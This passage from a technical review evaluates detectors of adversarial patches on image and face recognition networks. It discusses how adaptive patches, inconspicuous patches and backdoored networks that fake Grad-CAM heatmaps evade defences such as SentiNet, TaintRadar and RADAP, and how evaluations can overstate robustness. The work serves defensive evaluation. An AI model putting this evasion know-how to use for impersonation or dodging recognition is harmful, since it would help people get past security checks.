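The 100% success rate against SAC is higher than the 99.5% that the inconspicuous patches achieved on ResNet-50 without a defence, so the figures probably include only patches that had already worked without it.

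The large contrast for Jujutsu doesn't isolate the effect of low visibility, because patches with limited pixel changes still succeeded against it in 95.1% of cases even though people noticed them almost every time. SAC, which relies on a network trained to outline patches, stopped most of these patches but none of the inconspicuous ones, so visibility seems to matter much more for SAC.

Jujutsu may have failed for the same reason that SentiNet failed on spectacles. Jujutsu relies on a patch also working on other images, but Dutta and Zhang made each inconspicuous patch for a single photograph. A subtle pattern that depends on the pixels around it may lose its effect when Jujutsu moves it to another image. A bolder pattern made from one photograph can still work on others, as Li and colleagues' toaster patches often did. Dutta and Zhang don't report whether Jujutsu failed to locate the patches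 or located them but detected no effect after moving them. A finer heatmap would help only in the first case.

SentiNet would probably miss many of these patches too, because it has both problems. TaintRadar's result is harder to predict. It doesn't require the patch to work on other photographs, but it needs the suppression of other labels to be concentrated in the patch, and nobody appears to have checked whether that is true of these patches.

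The attack also worked on faces. Dutta and Zhang retrained the same four kinds of network to recognise ten people from the VGG Face dataset and tried three targets, including A.J. Buckley again. Average success ranged from 94.53% on ResNet-50 to 99.44% on VGG16. They didn't test any of the six defences on these faces. TaintRadar would have needed new settings, because its existing ones require a label to fall 14 places in the ranking and these networks had only ten labels.

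All the face attacks were digital. Each patch blends into one photograph, so an attacker could upload the altered photograph to a website much more easily than wear the patch in front of a camera. Dutta and Zhang did print patches for five kinds of object, and these changed the network's answer in 70% of cases on average. But they based the printed patches on an ordinary sticker design and counted any wrong answer as a success, so the result is weak evidence that someone could wear an inconspicuous patch and pass as a chosen person.

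## Do the detectors hold when the attacker knows how they work?

An attacker can read the SentiNet and TaintRadar papers before making a patch. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by its threat model. The threat model is the defender's statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that defenders should assume the attacker knows everything about their method, and that tests against uninformed attackers are of very limited use.

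The simplest adaptive attack on SentiNet is to make a patch for one wearer. Li and colleagues point out that such partial attacks count as adaptive against a detector built only for universal ones, and SentiNet caught 0.72% of their adversarial spectacles. However, Chou and colleagues never claimed that SentiNet could catch partial attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's threat model, so a fair adaptive test of SentiNet has to use universal patches.

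### SentiNet's own tests

Chou and colleagues considered attacks on each part of SentiNet separately. Their experiments on the heatmap used VGG-16 and ImageNet photographs.

They first found that someone who can change every pixel of a photograph can make Grad-CAM produce a heatmap of their choice. A patch gives much less control. When they changed only the top left corner and tried to move the highlighted region to the bottom right, it stayed near the altered pixels. They show this with example images but give no success rate.

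Chou and colleagues then tried to hide the patch by shrinking the heatmap. This worked, but the patch fooled the network less often. To see whether one patch could both fool the network and stay hidden, they tried several balances between the two aims, making 40 patches for each and putting every patch on 100 photographs. A patch counted as hidden if its overlap ratio with the Grad-CAM region was below 0.5. At the best balance, about 10% of attempts on average achieved both aims. They conclude that attacking Grad-CAM gives an adversary very little advantage.

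The average may understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one good patch. If four of the 40 patches always worked and the other 36 never did, the average would still be 10%, but an attacker could choose one of the four. Chou and colleagues describe the variation between patches as slight, which makes this extreme case unlikely, but they give no figure for the best patch. They also don't report results from running the rest of SentiNet on these images, so 10% isn't an evasion rate. SentiNet might recognise a patch when the mask contains only 40% of it, or miss one when the mask contains 60%.

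Chou and colleagues defend the other parts of SentiNet mainly by argument. An attacker might design a patch that makes the network give part of it a second label, so that SentiNet subtracts that part from the mask. They think such a patch would be very hard to make, and they invite other researchers to try. An attacker might also disrupt selective search, the algorithm that splits the picture into segments. After inspecting the algorithm, they judged that control over a small area wouldn't be enough to do this. They tested neither attack. On faces, an attacker may not need the first one, because the subtraction step can remove part of a patch anyway.

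Finally, an attacker who tampers with the network could train it to respond to SentiNet's noise pattern, which would spoil the control. Chou and colleagues answer that the operator can choose the pattern after receiving the network. Their face experiment weakly supports this, because noise and a checkerboard gave nearly the same results, but the experiment did not test an attack on the control.

### Patches that Grad-CAM barely highlights

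Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, had much more success at hiding patches. They wanted to test Grad-CAM itself. If an attacker changes only the pixels in a patch, the patch must have caused the wrong answer, so a reliable heatmap should highlight it.

The patches covered 8.2% of the image and usually sat in a corner, away from the main object. The table compares ordinary patches with ones also designed to keep Grad-CAM from highlighting them. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would have 8.2% of its total inside the patch.

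| Network | Target label reached, ordinary patch | Target label reached, hidden patch | Heatmap inside ordinary patch | Heatmap inside hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| VGG-19 variant trained for better heatmaps | 94.34% | 94.70% | 37.90% | 3.2% |

When the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, hiding the patch from the heatmap lowered the attacker's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG-19, by six to ten points on the next two networks and not at all on the last. Hiding the patch also didn't lower the success rate when any wrong label would do, which is the equivalent of dodging. On VGG-19, hidden and ordinary patches each changed the label of more than 99.9% of photographs, but the share of the heatmap inside the patch was 50.87% for ordinary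 patches and 2.61% for hidden ones.

Most of these patches were partial attacks, each made for a single photograph, so SentiNet might have missed them anyway. But Subramanya and colleagues also made 20 universal patches, one for each category in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. On new photographs, 19 of the patches reached their target in 84.5% to 99.9% of cases, while the patch for "cow" did so in only 34.3%. No patch contained more than 3.7% of the heatmap.

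These results look incompatible with the 10% that Chou and colleagues found, but the studies tested different networks. The universal patches that stayed hidden were tested on a network with 20 labels, while the VGG-16 network in the SentiNet tests had 1,000. The teams also searched for patches differently, and a more effective search could account for some of the gap.

They also defined "hidden" differently. Chou and colleagues measured how far the patch overlapped with the salient region, whereas Subramanya and colleagues measured the patch's share of the total heat. Patches with nearly the same share can lie inside or outside SentiNet's mask of the salient region, as two invented heatmaps show. Each has 196 cells, and the patch fills 16 of them. In the first, the patch cells have a value of 0.8 and all the others have a value of 1. The patch has 6.6% of the heat, but every cell passes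 SentiNet's cut-off of 15% of the maximum, so the mask contains the whole patch. In the second, 20 cells on a dog have a value of 1, the patch cells have 0.09 and the rest have 0. The patch has 6.7% of the heat and lies entirely outside the mask.

Both cases could cause SentiNet to miss the patch. In the first, the mask covers the entire picture and looks like a large harmless region unless the subtraction step isolates the patch. In the second, SentiNet transplants the dog instead of the patch. Subramanya and colleagues never ran SentiNet, so their results don't show how often it would fail.

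Their work does refute the more general idea that a patch must stay visible on the heatmap to keep most of its power. Other evidence supports this. Dutta and Zhang note that Karmon and colleagues had already disputed the claim that adversarial patches are inherently salient, and *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) documents Grad-CAM failures on a VGG-like network even without an attack.

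Another result from Subramanya and colleagues supports the removal test more. They made a second kind of heatmap by covering small squares of the image and measuring how far the label's score dropped. Patches designed to avoid Grad-CAM still accounted for 31.59% of this heatmap, nearly four times their share of the area, compared with 80.44% for ordinary patches. Covering the right pixels therefore still revealed much of the patch's influence, but TaintRadar relies on variants of Grad-CAM to choose which pixels to cover.

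### Attackers who have tampered with the network

SentiNet's threat model includes networks that an attacker has altered, and its best result on faces was on such a network. An attacker with that much access can also alter the heatmap. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* that a modified network can produce any chosen Grad-CAM heatmap with almost no change in accuracy. They also made a version that gives correct heatmaps until a particular pattern appears in the image.

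Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, tested this kind of tampering against SentiNet, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their trigger changed the label almost every time but left the heatmap looking as it would without the trigger. The trigger's overlap with SentiNet's mask was close to zero, compared with about 0.65 for an ordinary trigger.

They then trained a classifier to distinguish attacked images from clean ones using SentiNet's two measurements. It was right at least 97% of the time for ordinary triggers but at most 66.4% of the time for hidden ones, against 50% for guessing. This test made detection easier, because the classifier was trained on examples of the attack, while SentiNet fits its curve only to clean images. The network's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so checking that alone would not have revealed the attack.

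There is less evidence for faces. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) used ImageNet and MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. It reports that Grad-CAM failed to locate the triggers and concludes that the attack can bypass SentiNet. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the heatmaps rather than a detection rate.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) explain why Grad-CAM is vulnerable to tampering with the network. Grad-CAM usually explains a single logit, but the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A tampered network can therefore shift all the logits by the same amount, which changes the heatmap but not the probabilities. The researchers propose a version of Grad-CAM that uses these differences instead, and they found it resistant to this manipulation.

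TaintRadar already has part of this protection. Its first heatmap compares the predicted label with the others, so a change common to all the logits cancels out. Its suppression maps use one logit at a time, so the change doesn't cancel out there. Li and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which TaintRadar's final mask centred on ordinary planted triggers, but they didn't test triggers designed to mislead it.

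### TaintRadar's own tests

Li and colleagues ran three kinds of adaptive test, all on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs and a target false positive rate of 6%.

In the first, they tried to mislead TaintRadar about where the patch was. For each balance between fooling the network and misleading the detector, they applied 25 patches to 400 photographs. They measured the match between the estimated region E and the real patch G by intersection over union:

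IoU = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. As the attacker gave more weight to misleading the detector, the IoU fell, but the patches also fooled the undefended network less often. With TaintRadar in place, the attack success rate stayed below 10% throughout. Li and colleagues say that two related attacks, designed to shrink the region or move it to a chosen place, had similar results, but they give no figures.

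Chou and colleagues reported the same conflict between aims, but Subramanya and colleagues found it much weaker. Their patches avoided ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps for the target label, so they might not have avoided TaintRadar's maps, though nobody appears to have tested this.

For the second test, Li and colleagues chose target labels that already ranked high for the clean photographs, so that their rank would drop less. TaintRadar caught 91.78% of the 766 universal attacks that fooled the network, missing 63. It caught only 68.44% of the 789 successful partial attacks, missing 249. It had caught 91.5% to 98% of ordinary corner patches made from one photograph and designed for one size, although the set-ups weren't identical.

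TaintRadar's decision rule explains why such targets are difficult. If covering the patch restored the original ranking perfectly, a target that naturally ranks r-th would have a ranking change of r − 1. With the ImageNet threshold of 2, a target naturally in the top three would cause no alarm. The detections in this test must therefore have come from imperfect covering or from photographs in which the target ranked lower than usual. Li and colleagues give the second reason, saying that a label's rank changes with the conditions. On VGG-Face the threshold is 13, so, again with perfect covering, anyone naturally among the 14 best matches would cause no alarm, and people who look alike are likely to rank close together.

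Li and colleagues argue that the attack still heavily restricts an adversary, because it leaves only one usable label out of 1,000. This restriction matters most to an attacker who needs to pass as a particular person, and less to one who would accept any enrolled identity or only wants to avoid being recognised.

In the third test, Li and colleagues attacked the complete detector. They made a separate patch for each of 200 photographs and relaxed some physical requirements to help the attacker. They report that patches changing 7% of the image succeeded against TaintRadar 25% of the time, which they describe as 75% robustness, compared with 5% for an earlier defence.

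The 25% is hard to interpret because the paper describes the undefended baseline unclearly. It says that 79 images were misclassified without TaintRadar, but none as "toaster", the intended label. It doesn't explain whether it used the same patches against TaintRadar, or whether success against TaintRadar required the label "toaster". If the 25% refers to all 200 photographs and counts any wrong label, 50 attacks succeeded. If those were among the 79, TaintRadar caught only 29 of the 79, or 37%. If the 25% refers to the 79, about 20 succeeded and TaintRadar caught about 75%.

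The attack also seems to have been weak, since it never reached its target even on an undefended network. A disc 0.3 times as wide as the image covers about 7% of it, so these patches were probably similar in size to the medium toaster patches in the earlier tests. Those reached their target in at least 96% of attempts when designed for one size, and in 79% to 90% when designed for several. The test is therefore poor evidence that a defence can stop a better attack.

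### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Designers often test their own defences against adaptive attacks that turn out to be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them, though almost all had come with adaptive tests. The 13 didn't include TaintRadar or SentiNet, which Tramèr helped design, and they mostly dealt with small changes spread over a whole input, so the result isn't direct evidence about patches. But it does show that a designer's own failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

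One detector's designers had proposed a well-motivated attack on it, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the detector to withstand attacks. They found that the proposed attack targeted parts of the detector that it didn't need to fool. Correcting this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence where possible, or identifying the one or two parts that matter most. Chou and colleagues attacked SentiNet's heatmap but never the complete system. Tramèr and colleagues also consider it a warning sign if an adaptive attack does little better than an ordinary one. Li and colleagues' misdirection attack succeeded in less than 10% of attempts, while some ordinary universal patches in the bottom right corner got past TaintRadar in about 11.5% of attempts and others in almost none, depending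 on their size and design. The paper doesn't give the size or position of the misdirection patches, so it is unclear whether knowledge of the detector helped the attacker.

A lack of useful gradients is another common source of false confidence in a defense. Attackers usually improve a patch by following the gradient, but TaintRadar's yes-or-no masks don't provide a useful gradient, so Li and colleagues had to approximate that step. A poor approximation makes an attack fail even when an effective patch exists, so Carlini and colleagues recommend also trying attacks that need no gradients and checking that more computing time doesn't make the attack more successful.

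*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a known defence, substantially bypassed many of the defences it compared, including SAC, but left one called PAD largely unaffected. Many designers still haven't established whether their defences withstand such attacks. For example, *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), which covers the pixels behind a network's most influential concepts, lists attacks on its explanation method as future work.

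### What a convincing test on faces would measure

Li and colleagues state that their robustness results generalise to other tasks, but they report no adaptive test on faces. The face version of TaintRadar uses a different filling, a higher K and a much higher threshold, and its detection rate is 73% before the attacker adapts. In the ImageNet tests, an attacker had to move the heat onto the main object to hide a corner patch. On faces, spectacles already lie on the part that a clean heatmap highlights, so an attacker may not need to move the heat.

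The most useful result would be the share of all attempts that fool the face recognition system without raising an alarm. For the ordinary spectacles on VGG-Face with TaintRadar, this was about 26%. If an adaptive pair fooled the system only 60% of the time but TaintRadar caught just 10% of those successes, the undetected share would rise to 54%. An evaluation that reported only how often the spectacles fooled the system would miss this increase and make the adaptive pair seem less effective than the ordinary one.

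The researchers should first confirm that their attack works nearly every time on the system without the detector. They should then give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including how it generates random noise, but not the noise it will use on the next photograph. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them. They also ask for a curve of detection rates against false alarm rates, since results at a single threshold can make a detector look better than it is. For face recognition, the clean photographs used for that curve should include many people wearing ordinary glasses.

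Researchers should also combine the results of different attacks for each wearer. Suppose two spectacle designs each get past the detector for 20% of wearers. If they work for different people, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds for 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the best attack for each image, whereas Li and colleagues reported each attack separately.

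The test would need separate results for passing as one chosen person, passing as anyone enrolled and avoiding recognition, because a detector could stop the first and miss the others. It would also need many wearers. If an attack failed for all of 20 independently chosen people, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 people with no successful attacks. Digital tests could cover most of them with little effort, and the researchers could then print the most successful spectacles and film people wearing them.

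## Do later detectors avoid these weaknesses?

Most later methods avoid at least one weakness of SentiNet or TaintRadar, usually by adding a new assumption. Some find the patch without a Grad-CAM heatmap, some can detect a patch even if it doesn't work on other people's photographs, and some combine several views of one face.

Many later detectors also cover or repaint the suspicious area and run the network again. Their designers then report accuracy under attack, which is the share of attacked photographs that get the right name. This isn't comparable with a TPR, because a method can find every patch and still give the wrong name if too little of the wearer's face remains.

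### Digital watermarking, an earlier saliency defence

Hayes (2018) proposed a simpler use of saliency in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*. The method, digital watermarking, computes how strongly each input pixel affects the network's loss. Influential pixels tend to cluster inside a patch, so the method looks for unusually dense clusters, covers them and passes the covered image to the network. It has no second test of whether the region belongs to an attack.

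On a clean photograph, the densest cluster is often the object itself. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) makes this criticism of digital watermarking and reports that it cut accuracy on clean images by 22.8%. The loss was larger on faces in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which tested digital watermarking on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild that FaceNet had recognised correctly. With digital watermarking, FaceNet recognised only 37.1% of them. Under two patch attacks, its accuracy was 15.2% and 7.2% with digital watermarking, compared with 56.3% and 42.8% with no defence.

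Hayes's paper also presents attacks that bypass such defences. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested one of these defences, digital watermarking, on ImageNet. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the network kept 56% accuracy with patches of 42 × 42 pixels and 45% with patches of 60 × 60. When the attacker instead ran the defence on each image but computed gradients as if the covering step did nothing, accuracy fell to 13% and 5% respectively.

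### Jujutsu: a finer map and a safer place to paste

Jujutsu keeps SentiNet's transplant test but changes how it finds the region and where it pastes it. Its map shows how much each input pixel affects the predicted label's score, so it has the resolution of the photograph instead of a 14 × 14 grid. Such maps are noisy. Jujutsu therefore makes n copies of the photograph x with different random noise and averages their maps, a technique called SmoothGrad:

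map = (1/n) · Σ_i gradient(x + noise_i)

Jujutsu then smooths the result with a 51 × 51 pixel averaging filter, so an area with many influential pixels scores higher than a single strong pixel elsewhere. In one ImageNet test, the filter raised the detection rate from 91.93% to 98.35%. Jujutsu draws a square box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the picture. It never subtracts one label's region from another's, so it can't delete the patch the way SentiNet can.

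For the transplant, Jujutsu picks two clean photographs at random from a reserve of 1,000. It computes a saliency map of each and pastes the box over the part that matters least to the network. This avoids most of the obstruction that SentiNet has to measure with its noise control. Jujutsu raises an alarm only if the network gives both photographs the suspicious photograph's label.

This rule makes the detection rate easy to predict. If a patch works on a share p of photographs and the box contains all of it, both photographs should take on the label with a probability of about p². The smallest patch in the face test fooled the network in 83.22% of attempts. Squaring that gives 69.3%, and Jujutsu detected 69.1%. For the next size up, the prediction is 93.4%, and Jujutsu detected 95.2%. The weaker result on small patches can therefore be explained by the fact that they were less universal.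 By the same formula, spectacles that work on one other face in twenty would trigger an alarm 0.25% of the time. Jujutsu fixes the localisation problem in SentiNet but still depends on patches being universal.

Jujutsu raised no false alarms in the face test, which used square patches at random positions. *Jujutsu* explains that the box holds only part of a face, and pasting that part onto a photograph of someone else seldom makes the network identify that person as the face's owner. In photographs of objects, the box can contain a whole bird or dog, and about 4% of clean ImageNet photographs caused false alarms.

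Jujutsu handles those false alarms in its last step, which also recovers the correct label. It erases some or all of the box and fills the gap using a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. If the label stays the same after the repair, Jujutsu cancels the alarm. On ImageNet, this lowered the false positive rate to 1.74%, and Jujutsu detected 96.89% of attacks. SentiNet did worse on both measures in the same comparison, which didn't include faces.

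Jujutsu was less successful at restoring correct predictions on faces than on ImageNet. After it repainted the whole box, the network identified 64.56% of attacked people correctly, compared with 77.47% on ImageNet. When the box stayed blank, the figure for faces was 48.12%. A generator can create a plausible nose from the surrounding skin, but it has no information about the wearer's actual nose.

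Spectacles also fit poorly in a square box. In a separate test with patches of 36 × 96 pixels, Jujutsu used a rectangular box and caught 92.43% of the attacks on faces, but the test assumed that the defender knew the patch's shape. Dodging attacks, which have no chosen target, expose a larger weakness. A version of Jujutsu adapted to such attacks recovered the right label in 55.15% of cases and had a false positive rate of 44%.

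The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that trained the patch to reduce its own influence on the map. Average attack success over four datasets, including the faces, fell from 99% to 4.9%. This result may overstate Jujutsu's strength, because computing the map at every step made the search very slow. One patch took about 18 days, even after the researchers cut the noisy copies from 50 to five and the training photographs from 2,000 to 200. A faster approximation of the map might allow a stronger attack. Dutta and Zhang's inconspicuous patches, which weren't designed to evade Jujutsu, already did so on nearly every ImageNet photograph.

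### PatchCleanser: covering every position

A defender doesn't have to locate the patch. PatchCleanser slides a mask over the photograph, runs the network with the mask at each position and compares the labels. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first of two rounds. If every masked copy gets the same label, PatchCleanser accepts it. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask, again at every position, and looks for a masked copy whose label stays the same wherever the second mask goes. If there isn't one, it uses the majority label.

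The method has a guarantee for some photographs. Suppose a clean photograph of Ben keeps the label "Ben" under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch that one mask can cover.

1. In the first round, at least one mask hides the patch completely. That copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean photograph, so the network labels it "Ben". The copies therefore can't all agree on a wrong name.
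2. In the second round, PatchCleanser adds more masks to that copy. It stays "Ben" every time, because the clean photograph passed the test with every pair.
3. Now take a copy that the network labelled "Anna" because the patch was still visible. When the second mask reaches the patch, the label changes to "Ben". "Anna" is never stable, so PatchCleanser rejects it.

The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so it holds for universal and partial attacks, for dodging, and for an attacker who knows everything about the defence. It also needs no gradients or training. But it covers only clean photographs that pass the test with every pair of masks, and only patches that fit under one mask. An operator can't confirm the first condition from a photograph that may already contain a patch. Scattered patches made by He and colleagues still work despite the masks, and PatchCleanser certified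 some of the resulting wrong labels.

Spectacles break the conditions without any such effort. If the frames span three-quarters of the width of a square portrait, a square mask that covers them hides 56% of the picture. Few networks would recognise a face under one such mask, let alone two. A flat, wide mask would hide much less, but the defender would have to guess the shape.

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested PatchCleanser on a network that recognises 100 people. Under a dodging attack with spectacle-shaped patches, the network named only 5.18% of people correctly, compared with 63.21% for a more compact sticker. PatchCleanser also takes a lot of computation. With 36 mask positions, the first round runs the network 36 times, once for each masked copy of the image, and the second could take up to 36 more runs for each copy.

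### RADAP: a network trained to outline patches

RADAP, Liu and colleagues' own defence, was designed for faces. It trains a second network, called a segmenter, to mark which pixels belong to a patch. SAC, which Dutta and Zhang's patches defeated completely, works similarly, and RADAP differs mainly in its training. Liu and colleagues generate patches in random, blob-like shapes, often in several pieces, so that the segmenter doesn't rely on patches being square. They also weight errors along a patch's edge more heavily, because a strip left uncovered could still affect the answer.

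RADAP blanks out the marked pixels, so Liu and colleagues train the face network on photographs with random holes. When they covered the exact outline of the spectacles, an ordinarily trained network correctly identified 64.23% of people, and the one trained with holes identified 91.42%. The ordinary network's accuracy on clean photographs was 89.43%, so losing the area under the frames lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points even with perfect localisation. TaintRadar protects a network without this training, so hidden eyes are a more plausible cause of some of its misses than Li and colleagues suggested.

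The segmenter is a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool both it and the face recognition network with one pattern. To make this harder, RADAP divides the segmenter's mask into an 8 × 8 grid. On a 112 × 112 image, each block has 14 × 14 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 pixels in a block, RADAP covers the whole block, and otherwise it covers none of it. The attacker must therefore hide almost all of the patch from the segmenter, because 15 marked pixels out of 196 are enough for RADAP to cover a block.

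The table gives the share of people named correctly under dodging attacks on the 100-person network.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Spectacles | Respirator mask | Spectacles, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 0.44% | 5.18% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 30.76% | 79.24% | 14.42% |
| RADAP without the grid | 94.00% | 91.39% | 87.46% | 16.45% |
| RADAP with the grid | 94.01% | 84.72% | 83.55% | 82.85% |

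Without the grid, RADAP does almost as well as it would if given the patch's exact outline, so its segmenter finds ordinary eyeglass patches nearly perfectly. RADAP does equally well against impersonation attacks. It doesn't rely on a heatmap or on the patch transferring to other faces.

It also works on networks that output embeddings, which neither SentiNet's nor TaintRadar's designers tested. Liu and colleagues applied the segmenter to five such networks without retraining it. They set each threshold to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured what share of genuine pairs the system still accepted when the person wore adversarial spectacles. The share ranged from 73.10% to 97.73% with the grid and never exceeded 6.46% with SAC. The result matters because most commercial systems compare embeddings, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial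 attacks* (2026) warns that detectors designed for object recognition often fail on such networks.

The last column of the table warrants more caution. The adaptive attack lowered RADAP's accuracy by less than two percentage points with the grid and by 75 points without it. Tramèr and colleagues would count the small drop as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues describe how the attacker approximates the segmenter's yes-or-no threshold, but not how the attacker gets a useful gradient through the grid.

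The grid's rule would also miss a patch whose pixels are spread thinly. A patch with 14 pixels in each of the 64 blocks would have 896 pixels, or 7.1% of the image, slightly more than Sharif and colleagues' spectacles fill. RADAP would cover none of these pixels, even if the segmenter marked them all. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a patch can fool a face network, and it would be hard to print and wear.

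A segmenter can also miss patches unlike its training examples. By default, the training and test patches could change each pixel's brightness by at most 30% of the full range, whereas printed frames can have any colours. All the attacks were digital.

### DIFFender: areas that a diffusion model can't restore

Wei and colleagues' own defence, DIFFender, replaces the trained segmenter with a general image generator, a diffusion model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like by learning to remove noise from them. Wei and colleagues first tried adding noise to a patched photograph and using the model to remove it. A little noise left the patch intact, and enough noise to destroy the patch also destroyed the rest of the picture. At an intermediate level, the model restored most of the scene consistently, but its results varied where the patch was.

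DIFFender turns that failure into a locator:

1. It adds a medium amount of noise to the photograph.
2. It asks the model to clean the noisy photograph twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. It averages the difference between the two results over three repetitions and applies a threshold to get a mask.
4. It smooths and slightly enlarges the mask, then has the same model repaint the area.

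Wei and colleagues normally use a prompt tuned on eight attacked images instead of a fixed phrase. Cleaning takes a single step, but repainting takes the full process and is slower, so an operator can repaint only the photographs in which cleaning finds something.

The face test used the same prompt that had been tuned on objects. Its attacks were GDPA, which optimises a patch's pattern and position, and RHDE, which searches for the best place to put an ordinary sticker.

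| Defence | Clean photographs | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| Jedi | 100.0% | 74.2% | 43.9% |
| SAC | 100.0% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| DIFFender | 100.0% | 81.1% | 60.7% |

DIFFender improved accuracy under both attacks without reducing accuracy on clean photographs. Its improvement was most notable against RHDE, the cartoon-sticker attack, where the other two methods barely helped. A cartoon sticker has no optimised texture to recognise, but it still looks out of place on a face. Even with DIFFender, the system misidentified almost four in ten people with a well-placed sticker.

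Neither face attack was adapted to DIFFender. Wei and colleagues did use adaptive attacks on ImageNet, and DIFFender's accuracy stayed at 88.3% for patches that filled 5% of the image, the size used for tuning. In a test of larger patches, accuracy fell to 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. DIFFender also depends on patches looking unnatural, which explains why Dutta and Zhang's inconspicuous patches defeated it easily.

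### AmI: comparing the network with an altered copy

AmI looks for the attack inside the network and ignores its position in the photograph. Tao and colleagues introduced it in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). They first find neurons tied to facial features people can recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the nose neurons, they replace the nose in a photograph with someone else's and note which neurons change. They also keep the original nose, change the rest of the face and note which neurons stay the same. They select the neurons that pass both tests.

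AmI then makes a copy of the face network that strengthens the outputs of these neurons and weakens the others. On a clean face, the original and the copy should identify the same person, because both can use the features. If an attack works through other neurons, the copy should identify a different person from the original, and AmI raises an alarm. This test requires no assumptions about the patch's size, shape or effect on other faces.

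AmI's weak point is its assumption that attacks avoid the feature neurons. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini reduced its detection rate to zero with attacks that only had to make the system give a wrong name and weren't designed to evade the detector. Those attacks changed the whole image, so they don't show how well AmI would detect adversarial spectacles. But spectacles lie across the eyes and probably affect the eye neurons directly, in which case the altered copy could amplify the attack.

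### Moving the camera

Every method so far is limited by working from a single photograph. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes EAD, which uses images of the face from several angles. One network combines the views into an estimate of the person's identity, and a second directs the camera's next move to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended EAD into REIN-EAD in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. REIN-EAD plans several moves ahead and takes up to 16 steps instead of four.

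Both methods use ArcFace embeddings to check whether two faces match, so they need no list of names or target label. The tests use 3D computer models of celebrity faces, with patches that fill 8% of the image. Yang and colleagues limited the camera's rotation so that it couldn't turn until the patch was out of view. The hardest ordinary attack, 3DAdv, optimises adversarial glasses to keep working when the view shifts by up to 15 degrees. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better for the defender.

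| Defence | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Impersonation, worst adaptive attack | Dodging, 3DAdv | Dodging, worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 100.0% | 98.00% | 100.0% |
| SAC | 64.64% | 67.68% | 78.57% | 92.85% |
| EAD | 7.21% | 9.38% | 13.68% | 22.11% |
| REIN-EAD | 7.37% | 7.37% | 13.54% | 14.43% |

Most of the improvement came from the learned combination of views, and choosing the camera angles helped further. When the camera moved at random and the system simply combined the results, 3DAdv impersonation still succeeded in 76.77% of cases.

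These are among the best adaptive results for faces. The tests included attacks on the whole system as well as on each network separately, and they covered dodging, which Jujutsu handles badly. But the sample is small: Yang and colleagues used 100 pairs of identities for each goal, and 7.37% is seven successes in 95, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 14%. Every face was also a simulation with a digitally rendered patch. Real people blink, talk and turn their heads between views, and a fixed camera at a door can't move around them.

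### Extra sensors and broader detectors

Some recent face detectors look for fake material in front of the camera without checking its effect on the recognition network. *FMA-Net* (2026) combines colour, depth and infrared images to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a printed face, a mask or another disguise. Its error, counting both accepted attacks and rejected real faces, averaged 3.15% over nine kinds of attack held out from training. On one of these, partial paper glasses, its error was zero, compared with 41.18% for a baseline that used only colour images.

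Adversarial spectacles made from printed paper might look much the same to these sensors whatever their pattern. However, the test involved no adversarial patterns, and Sharif and colleagues glued their paper onto real glasses. *FMA-Net* also describes eyewear as a remaining difficulty, because the signs of a fake cover only a small area and can resemble ordinary glasses. A depth map estimated from the colour photograph may be a poor substitute for a real sensor, since *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) shows that face patches can disrupt both depth maps and recognition.

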